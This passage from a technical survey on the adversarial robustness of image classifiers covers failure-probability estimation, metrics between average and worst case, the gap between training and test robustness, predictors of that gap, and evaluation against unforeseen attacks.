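3. Multiply the running estimate of p, which starts at 1, by the share of samples at or above the level.
4. Discard the samples below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
5. Move each sample by M small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out.
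6. Return to step 2, and stop once the level has reached zero.

If five rounds each keep 10% of the samples and 40% reach zero in the sixth, the estimated probability of an error is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. The procedure also stops and returns zero if the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Without this rule, it would never finish on an image that has no errors.

Webb and colleagues mostly used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, which takes about ten million passes through the network per round. At those settings, splitting needs about 60 million passes when p is 10⁻⁶, while plain sampling needs 100 million to reach a 10% error. Each further tenfold decrease in p adds only one round of splitting, so at 10⁻¹⁰ splitting needs about 100 million passes, compared with a trillion for plain sampling.

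One test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and that the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the rest. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures even with ten billion samples, and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. On a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever plain sampling was practical.

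The random steps have to explore the whole region above each level, and taking too few biases the estimate. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST for similarly accurate estimates. The method can miss a small region of errors if no sample reaches it, so an estimate of zero does not prove that there are no errors.

### Between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, place random noise and the worst case on a single scale. For each image they compute

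$$\|L\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At q = 1 this is the average loss over random changes, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 99% of changes and 5 for the remaining 1%:

| q | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.15 | 0.51 | 3.15 | 4.77 | 5 |

When q is large, the result depends almost entirely on rare, harmful perturbations, which plain sampling tends to miss. Rice and colleagues instead weight the probability of drawing each sample by Lᵗ, raise t from 0 to q during sampling, and take the geometric mean of the losses.

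Robey and colleagues object that no value of q translates into a definite level of robustness. They prefer to fix a tolerance τ and count the images whose failure probability stays within it:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{p_i\le\tau\}.$$

The matching quantity for a loss is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most τ. In the example this is 0.1 at τ = 1% and jumps to 5 at τ = 0.5%. Such jumps make it hard to train on, so Robey and colleagues use an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share τ of changes:

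$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\tau}=\min_a\Big\{a+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[\max(L-a,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example it is 1.08 for the worst 5% of changes, 2.55 for the worst 2% and 5 for the worst 1%. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes another way to avoid the jump, which gives each image a penalty of min(p/τ, 1). This penalty rises steadily until p reaches the tolerance τ.

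Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with CVaR and compared them with other methods at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages:

| Training | No attack | PGD attack | ProbAcc, τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

On most images, the CVaR network withstood at least 99% of random perturbations, but an adversarial attack with the same perturbation budget succeeded on almost all of those images.

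### The PRBench comparison

PRBench compares 13 training methods using 229 models across seven datasets and ten architectures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. They suggest there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

That conclusion depends on which images are counted. PRBench calculates its probabilistic scores only on images that the model classified correctly before any change, while its robust accuracy covers the whole test set. Multiplying a probabilistic score by ordinary accuracy makes the two comparable, because initial mistakes then count as failures. The last two columns of the table give these products, calculated from the published figures, for five CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture under uniform noise. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several PGD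 attacks and trains on the resulting example surrounded by the largest region of errors. All values are percentages.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | ProbAcc at radius 0.03, correct images | ProbAcc at radius 0.03, all images | Average PR at radius 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 66.4 |
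| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 82.4 |

ProbAcc uses a tolerance of 1%. On correctly classified images, adversarial training scores well above noise training. Over all images, noise training leads by seven points, and standard adversarial training scores below even ordinary training. Noise training is also faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the training data compared with 30. At four times the radius, adversarial training scores higher both on correctly classified images and over all images.

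Robey and colleagues' code includes misclassified images. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an error, since a model that stays wrong under noise is not robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each prediction with the correct label, so a prediction that stays wrong still counts as wrong. This method is better for estimating how often a deployed model will be right, while PRBench's method isolates the effect of the noise.

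### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj still use an attack, but restrict where it searches. For an ℓ2 budget ε, they pick a random direction and find the smallest angle from it at which a perturbation of length ε causes an error. The adversarial sparsity of an image is the average of this angle over many random directions. A larger average suggests that harmful perturbations are scarcer. They estimate each angle by binary search, running PGD inside a cone around the chosen direction at each step. For ℓ∞, they start from a random corner of the permitted cube and count how many pixel values the attack must be allowed to change to cause an error.

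The sparsity figures cover only images where an attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, two large networks of the same architecture had robust accuracies of 80.5% and 80.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but sparsities of 0.590 and 0.545 radians, or about 34° and 31°. An undefended network had a sparsity of 0.180 radians. Sampling 100 directions per image leaves an error of about 0.002, which is too small to explain the gap between the two robust networks.

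It is less clear that the gap reflects the number of harmful changes. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route across it, and the angle a satisfies roughly sin a = d/ε. For a fixed ε, sparsity then depends only on the minimal distance. If the distances of the vulnerable images were spread evenly between 0 and ε, their average sparsity would be 0.57, close to both networks' scores. Sparsity adds information beyond the minimal distance only where the boundary is curved or the errors lie in several separate regions.

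Sparsity and adversarial severity are also hard to compare between models with different robust accuracies, because the models are measured on different sets of images. Under ℓ∞, networks with higher robust accuracy often had lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training makes networks robust on the images that had the fewest harmful perturbations, so the images that remain vulnerable are harder. Comparing models on the same images would avoid this problem.

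Measured sparsity also depends on whether PGD finds the adversarial examples inside each cone. JPEG compression, a defence with 0% robust accuracy, raised ℓ∞ sparsity from 56.8 pixel values to 80.9, and Olivier and Raj take this as evidence of partial protection. They attacked through a differentiable version of the compression to limit gradient masking, but measured sparsity would also rise if PGD still missed adversarial examples.

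### GREAT Score and generated images

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, sample images rather than changes. They want the mean minimal distance over the whole data distribution instead of one test set, so they draw new images from a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network. Each generated image gets the score

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{f_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x),\;0\Big\},$$

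where f_k is the model's confidence in class k, between 0 and 1. The GREAT Score is the average of g. It takes one forward pass per image and no gradients, so it also works on commercial services that return only confidences. On CIFAR-10 it was roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on the mean minimal ℓ2 distance for the generated images. It applies to real data only if the generator matches the real distribution and produces images of the requested class. The bound also needs a limit on how fast confidence can change, and the formula follows if the gap between the two confidences falls by at most √(2/π), about 0.8, per unit of ℓ2 change. Averaging the classifier's outputs over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 would enforce that limit, but the score is computed from single passes without noise, and an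 ordinary network may not satisfy it. As with the adversarial hypervolume, multiplying a network's scores by 100 inflates the result. It pushes g towards its maximum of 1.25 on nearly every correctly classified image, so a vulnerable but confident network can get an excellent GREAT Score.

The published tests do not expose this weakness. The average score stayed below the average distance found by an attack for all 17 CIFAR-10 models, but Li and colleagues had left out models with no robust accuracy. The rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66. It rose to 0.90 after they tuned the output layer to match attack results on the generated images, but this tuning loses some of the advantage of not needing attacks.

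With 500 images, Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees the average score only to within 0.80 at 95% confidence, a margin larger than any uncalibrated CIFAR-10 score (all were below 0.6). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a margin of about 0.08, but this is still too wide to separate many of the models.

### When a failure probability is the right measure

A failure probability is a suitable measure for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, provided that ν resembles the noise the system will meet. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network probably cannot be made perfectly robust, and the manufacturer needs to know whether the risk of failure is low enough.

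The probability that a random perturbation causes an error is also a useful measure when an attacker can only make random attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at one in a million, an attacker who makes a million attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Similar arithmetic applies to repeated attempts on language models.

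An attacker who can optimise needs only one failing point, however rare such points are. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more in that case, and that errors may even have probability zero. Robustness to random noise and robustness to attack can differ widely, as they do for PRBench's noise-trained network. On images it classified correctly, the network withstood uniform noise of radius 0.03 with an average probability of 99.12%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

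## Measuring the gap between training and test robustness

Adversarial training can make a network robust on almost every training image and still leave it vulnerable on new images from the same source. The robust generalisation gap measures the difference:

$$\text{gap}=\text{robust accuracy on the training set}-\text{robust accuracy on the test set}.$$

A network with 90% robust accuracy on its training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 40 percentage points.

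Training and test robust accuracy have to be measured on the same saved network, using the same attack with the same budget, steps and restarts. The robust accuracy in a training log is unsuitable because it was measured while the weights were still changing, on images that the training code had randomly cropped or flipped, and usually with a short attack. Subtracting AutoAttack accuracy on the test set from a logged PGD accuracy would give a number that includes the difference between the two attacks as well as the gap.

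Even when the same attack is used on both sets, its errors may not cancel. If the attack misses harmful changes on 1% of the training images and 4% of the test images, the measured gap is 3 points too small. If it misses more on the training images, the measured gap is too large. So although each measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gap. Sampling error is easier to handle, since with 10,000 images from each set and robust accuracies of 80% and 60%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points.

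### Why a gap of zero can be bad

A small gap is good only if robust accuracy on the test set is high. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two ways and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. The table gives their error rates as percentage accuracies:

| Training | No attack, training set | No attack, test set | Gap | PGD, training set | PGD, test set | Robust gap |
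|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 89.55 | 10.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 73.66 | 26.34 | 99.98 | 41.08 | 58.90 |

The ordinary network has no robust gap because the attack succeeded on every image in both the training and test sets. The adversarially trained network has a gap of 58.90 points, but only it has any robustness on new images. Ranking the two networks by smallest gap would therefore put the less robust one first.

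The gap between a network's robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set shows why it scores poorly under attack, which the test score alone does not show. A network can score 41% on the test set because it never learned to resist the attack during training, or because it learned to do so only on its training images. A larger network or longer training might help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

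### Why robust learning needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues reported an early sign of the problem in a CIFAR-10 network with 47% robust test accuracy. The network classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so its main failure was in generalising robustness. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% and the gap was small.

Schmidt and colleagues proposed a theoretical explanation based on a simple model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers:

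$$x = y\,\theta + \eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The learner does not know θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ may grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get the weights w. It then classifies a new input x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x.

Suppose d is 100 million, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 50. After one training example, the noise in each weight is about 50 times as large as the signal. The learner still classifies ordinary inputs almost perfectly, because the signal adds up over 100 million entries while the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker who may move every input value by 0.25 can move each one against the sign of its weight. Every such change lowers the score, and together they lower it by about ten times its usual size. Averaging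 n training examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the learner needs about 120 examples to bring its robust error below 1%.

In general, this learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d for robustness, while a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can do much better. With fewer than ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant factor, any learner's expected robust error is close to one half, which is about the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

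In their second model, every input value is +1 or −1, which resembles MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but one example is enough if the classifier first rounds each value to +1 or −1. This is consistent with the small gap between training and test robustness on MNIST.

These theorems describe how the amount of data needed grows with the number of dimensions, but they can't be used to calculate how many photographs a network needs for CIFAR-10. Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are consistent with the theorems. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy on unmodified images levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

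### Robust overfitting

The gap also depends on how long training lasts. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, robustness keeps rising on the training set but falls on the test set. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks, by contrast, usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, as training continues.

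They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and reduced the size of the training steps after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first reduction and then declined. The same happened on other datasets and with a different norm. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent, calculated from the published error rates:

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | At the end | Loss |
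|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet figure varied by about 9 points, but the decline is much larger than that.

Early stopping, which means keeping the network from the best point in training, avoids most of this loss. It also changed the comparison between training methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance over plain PGD training, but plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end of training. Much of its apparent advantage had therefore come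 from stopping at the right time. These best figures are slightly too high, because the researchers used the test set to choose when to stop.

Neither smoother reductions in step size nor larger networks prevented robust overfitting. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation reduced it, but none beat early stopping on its own.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) also report in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that the loss under attack overfits more severely than the error rate. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the average test loss under attack rose to around 4, whereas assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Most of the excess came from images the network already misclassified, where it had become very confident in the wrong answer. Stopping training when this loss starts to rise may therefore give a different network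 from stopping based on robust accuracy.

Memorisation is one possible cause of robust overfitting. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set, even though there was nothing general to learn. Plain PGD training failed to converge on the same data, apparently because its gradients were unstable. The researchers argue that adversarial training forces a network to be certain about images near the decision boundary, whose attacked versions should get less confident labels. Penalising overconfident predictions removed much of the overfitting in their tests, which supports this explanation.

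### What extra and generated data changed

If the shortage of data causes part of the gap, more data should help. Rice and colleagues beat early stopping with one method, adding unlabelled images and training on labels predicted by a model. Robust test accuracy still varied widely from one epoch to the next, so they had to choose carefully which epoch's model to use.

By 2021 the gap on CIFAR-10 had shrunk to about 20 points, from about 53 for the network of Schmidt and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues summarise work by Gowal and colleagues in 2020 and Rebuffi and colleagues in 2021 as reaching about 80% robust accuracy on the training set and 60% on the test set. Only about 13 points of the reduction come from better test robustness. The other 20 come from lower robustness on the training set, which the later networks no longer fit completely.

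Images from a generative model can replace extra photographs, and they greatly improved the robust test accuracy of Guo and colleagues' network. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that correcting a network's reliance on image backgrounds significantly reduces the gap between training and test robustness.

### Measures meant to predict the gap

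Researchers have also tried to predict the gap using only the trained network and its training images. A reliable predictor would help when fresh data are scarce, and might suggest what to change in training. The usual candidates fall into five families. In the formulas below, averages are over training images and x* is the attacked version of image x.

**Weight norms** measure the size of the network's weights. One version adds up the squared weights in each layer i, multiplies the totals and takes the logarithm:

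$$\log\prod_i \|W_i\|_F^2.$$

Large weights allow a network to represent more complicated functions, including ones that fit only the training set. Xiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in average loss under attack that grows with the product of the layer norms and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. The bound exceeds a billion for their CIFAR-10 networks, so it is too loose to estimate the size of the gap. But adversarially trained networks had larger weight norms than ordinary ones, and a stronger penalty on large weights reduced both the norms and the gap. The stronger penalty also made the networks fit the training set less well.

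**Margins** measure how confidently the network gets an image right. With p_k as its confidence in class k on a scale from 0 to 1, the average margin under attack is

$$\mathbb E\Big[p_y(x^*)-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x^*)\Big].$$

**Smoothness** measures how much the network's scores f change when the image changes. One version is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|_1}{\|x'-x\|_\infty}\Big].$$

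**Flatness** concerns changes to the weights rather than the image. The weights with the lowest loss on the training set are rarely the best ones for the test set. If the loss is nearly flat around them, this mismatch should do little harm. Writing L*(w) for the average loss under attack with weights w, Stutz and colleagues measure

$$\mathbb E_\nu\big[L^*(w+\nu)\big]-L^*(w),$$

where ν is a random change to the weights. A larger value means a sharper minimum.

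**The input-gradient norm** is the average steepness of the loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_x L(w,x,y)\|_2\big].$$

Networks with small weights, large margins, smooth outputs and flat minima should have a smaller gap, according to conventional arguments. The evidence for such claims often came from a few networks trained in similar ways.

### The test on 1,344 networks

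In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied the architecture, training method, number of attack steps in training, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The four training methods were ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES and the related method MART. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, the gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks were robust on every training image, but none was robust on more than 65% of test images.

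For each measure, they calculated the Kendall rank correlation τ with the gap. It compares every pair of networks:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A τ of 1 means the measure and the gap rank all the networks identically, and a τ of −1 means they rank them in opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of 0.8 means the two rankings agree on 90% of pairs of networks.

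A correlation across all the networks can hide what happens under particular settings, so Kim and colleagues also calculated τ in two other ways. First, they grouped networks that differ in one setting but share the other seven, calculated τ within each group, and averaged over the groups. Second, they fixed one setting, such as the architecture, and calculated τ over all the networks that share it.

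The first method gave very large standard deviations. When only early stopping was changed, τ for the input-gradient norm was −0.50 ± 0.69, so the relationship was reversed in many groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that no measure estimates the gap perfectly and that averages of this kind may hide the underlying trend.

Part of the spread is unavoidable, however. The number of attack steps had only two settings, so each group contained two networks and its τ had to be +1 or −1. For the average loss under attack, the mean τ over these groups was −0.86. Values of +1 and −1 with that mean have a standard deviation of 0.51, the published figure, even though τ was −1 in 93% of the groups.

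The second method gave steadier results and showed when some measures work. The product of layer norms had a τ of only 0.18 over all networks, but 0.37 ± 0.03 within a single architecture, because larger networks have larger norms regardless of their gap. The thickness of the decision boundary predicted the gap well among networks trained with plain PGD but not across training methods. The earlier study that recommended this measure had compared only PGD-trained networks.

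The next table shows τ between each of seven measures and the gap. "Robust networks" are those with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. The last column compares only networks whose losses on those images are within 0.1 of each other. The path norm is a weight norm calculated by squaring every weight, feeding in an image of all ones and adding up the outputs.

| Measure | All networks | Robust networks | Similar training loss |
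|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 ± 0.14 |
| Product of layer norms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 ± 0.10 |
| Margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 ± 0.16 |
| Change in scores per unit of change in the image | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.11 ± 0.15 |
| Sharpness of the ordinary loss | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 ± 0.19 |
| Average sharpness of the loss under attack | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 ± 0.17 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 ± 0.16 |

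The margin correlated most strongly with the gap, but in the opposite direction to the conventional prediction. Networks with larger margins on attacked training images had larger gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation. But the result follows partly from how the gap is defined. Networks with large margins on attacked training images have high robust training accuracy, and the gap is that accuracy minus robust test accuracy, which never exceeded 65%. Among networks with similar training loss, the correlation almost disappears.

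A larger gap also did not mean less robustness on new images. Across all the networks, those with larger margins under attack tended to have higher robust test accuracy (τ = 0.60). The average training loss under attack probably has an optimum, since the most robust networks had a loss between 0.5 and 1.0, and networks that reduced it further often did worse.

The correlations between flatness and the gap were weak or had the wrong sign. Among networks trained without early stopping, sharper minima were associated with smaller gaps. Smoothness did not guarantee a small gap either.

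The input-gradient norm was the most consistent predictor of the gap. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, even among networks with similar training loss. But large gradients aren't necessarily desirable. An undefended network can have large gradients and a gap of zero, and the correlation between the gradient norm and robust test accuracy was only −0.17.

Combining measures improved the predictions. On robust networks, a linear formula based on the input-gradient norm and the loss under attack gave predictions that correlated with the gap at τ = 0.81. Such formulas explained about 90% of the variation in the gap. For robust test accuracy, which matters more to a user, formulas that combined the loss under attack with one other measure explained at most 48% of the variation.

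### How far the results extend

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Margins and the input-gradient norm remained correlated with the gap on all three. The path norm did not, with a τ of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-100 value rose to 0.55 within a single architecture. The researchers could not condition on the other settings because many of these models lack training details.

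The main study measured all its gaps with a PGD attack of only ten steps, because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. As a check, Kim and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10. For all but two of them, the AutoAttack gaps had an almost linear relationship with the PGD gaps. This is reassuring about well-tested public models, but the check did not include any of the main study's 1,344 networks. Many of those were trained against a one-step attack, which can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks, so their gaps are less certain.

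### The disagreement about flat minima

Stutz and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about flatness. They found that minima became sharper as a network overfitted, so early stopping gave a flatter one. Training methods that improved robustness, including TRADES and MART, also led to flatter minima.

Stutz and colleagues' measure avoids a problem with many earlier ones. Multiplying the weights by suitable constants can change a network's apparent sharpness without changing any of its predictions. In one of their networks, the largest curvature of the loss fell from 1,990 to 505 after one such rescaling and rose to 7,936 after another. They therefore limit the random change to each layer to a fraction of that layer's size, up to one half.

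Stutz and colleagues measure flatness on test images and compare it with the test loss under attack, while Kim and colleagues measure it on training images and compare it with the gap between training and test robustness. Measuring flatness on test images makes it less useful as a predictor, because anyone who has those images can attack them directly.

The results agree on the nearest comparable question. In Kim and colleagues' data, flatter networks tended to be more robust on new images (τ = −0.42 between average sharpness under attack and robust test accuracy). Sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps between training and test robustness (τ = −0.36), probably because many of them had almost no robustness and so almost no gap. Among robust networks, this correlation weakened to −0.15.

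Flatness may therefore help explain why some training methods work, but it is a poor way to estimate how much robustness a network will lose on new images. A lower test loss under attack also does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found that training with softened or partly random labels reduced that loss without similarly reducing robust error.

### Whether a predictor can be trusted

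Dong and colleagues tested several complexity measures on a set of networks, including some trained on random labels. Those trained on random labels fit their training sets but learn nothing that helps them classify new images, so a good measure should distinguish them from the others. The measures could not explain the differences in robust generalisation.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can greatly alter them while test error barely changes. They trained a 50-layer network on different amounts of Fashion-MNIST data. With one common optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not fall steadily. When they cut Adam's learning rate tenfold, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by four orders of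 magnitude. Test error was similar in all three cases.

Zhang and Louis also prove that, for some networks, two training schedules can give the same predictions at every step while the weights grow enormously under one of them. A measure based on the raw size of the weights would have very different values for the two networks, even though their predictions are identical. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should change when a different optimiser produces a functionally different network, but they object to measures that change when the predictions do not.

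Their experiments concern ordinary generalisation, but the objection also applies to robustness. Multiplying a network's scores by 100, which inflates the adversarial hypervolume and the GREAT Score, also changes the margin and the input gradients but not the true robust gap. Such rescaling can therefore distort the two best predictors in Kim and colleagues' study. Their combined formula was fitted to networks from one family of training recipes on one dataset, so anyone using it elsewhere would first have to check it against measured gaps.

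### Holding out data and attacking it

Someone with a few thousand unused labelled images can simply measure the gap:

1. Before training, set aside part of the training data as a validation set. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images would give a standard error of about 0.7 points near 50% robust accuracy.
2. After each epoch, attack the validation images with a short PGD attack and save the network whenever its robust accuracy reaches a new high.
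3. When training ends, take the best saved network and run a strong attack, such as AutoAttack, on the test set. Use the test set only at this stage.
4. Run the same attack on a random sample of unaltered training images of the same size as the test set.
5. Report both robust accuracies as well as the gap.

If the network's robust accuracy is 95% on the training images and 45% on the test images, more varied data or earlier stopping may help. If the figures are 48% and 45%, the network often fails to resist the attack even on the training images, and closing the gap would help very little. Between two networks that have passed the same tests, the one with the higher robust test accuracy is better, even if its gap is larger.

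## Testing attacks the model was not trained on

A network that is robust on new images can still fail against a new kind of attack. The adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier withstood most ℓ∞ attacks on test images, but small ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes fooled it. To measure how far robustness carries over to unforeseen attacks, meaning kinds of attack not used in training, researchers hold out attacks as well as images.

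### Setting up the test

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) define the "knowledge set" as the attacks that a developer may use to train and select a model. The developer has full knowledge if this set includes every test attack, partial knowledge if it includes some, and no knowledge if it includes none. Unforeseen attacks belong to the partial case, which Dai and colleagues consider the most realistic for image classifiers because developers know today's attacks, which future attackers can still use.

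A test of carry-over then takes six steps:

1. Write down the knowledge set, including any attack that helped to choose the settings or the final model.
2. Hold out whole types of change. For a model trained on ℓ2 changes up to 0.5, a test at 0.75 only raises the budget, and a new search algorithm at 0.5 only improves the search.
3. Choose several strengths for each held-out type, from nearly harmless to very damaging.
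4. Confirm that people can still recognise the attacked images.
5. Run each attack with the model's own gradients and look for gradient masking, as for any robust accuracy.
6. Report the accuracy for each attack, an average and a worst case.

Worst-case accuracy can mean the lowest accuracy on any one attack or the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. The first measure assumes an attacker who uses the same attack on every image. The second assumes one who picks the best attack for each image, which can do more damage. If a model scores 60% against each of two attacks and no image is misclassified under both, the model classifies only 20% of the images correctly under both attacks.

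### What the held-out attacks change

Most of these attacks still use PGD, but the search adjusts the settings of a distortion instead of the pixels. An attack A turns an image x and a list of settings δ into

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

| Type of change | Example | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Another norm | ℓ1 | pixel values, with a limit on the sum of the changes |
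| Spatial distortion | StAdv, Elastic | how far each pixel moves, with neighbours moving together |
| Colour | ReColor | a rule that maps old colours to new ones |
| Compression | JPEG | the frequency values that a JPEG file stores for each small patch |
| Weather | Snow, Fog | the intensity of snowflakes, or the settings of a fog generator |
| Patterns | Gabor, Wood | the settings of noise or of wood-like rings laid over the image |
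| Perceptual distance | PPGD, LPA | pixel values, with a limit on how different the image looks |

Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the perceptual attacks in 2021. These attacks measure distance with LPIPS, which feeds both images through a trained network and compares the activations inside it. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than ℓp norms do. PPGD takes a gradient step and projects the image back within the LPIPS limit, while LPA adds a penalty to its loss when the image exceeds the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained networks on such attacks, and Dai and colleagues report that these networks had some robustness to ℓp, ReColor and StAdv attacks, which were not used in training.

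Random versions of these distortions are a poor substitute for attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues found that a random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, whereas the gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

The budget ε has a different meaning for each attack, so equal values don't mean equal difficulty. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, address this by comparing a model with specialists, which are networks trained on the very attack in the test. For an attack A at six strengths, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a model M is

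$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under an attack of a given strength. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that any model of a fixed architecture reaches at that strength when trained against that attack.

To choose the strengths, Kang and colleagues first find a range for each attack. At the bottom, a specialist does about as well as an ordinary network does on unmodified images. At the top, the specialist's accuracy drops below 25% or people become confused by the images. The researchers then test strengths that double from one end to the other, and keep the six whose ATA values come closest to those for ℓ∞. These are some of the resulting ATA values, in percent, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

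| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |

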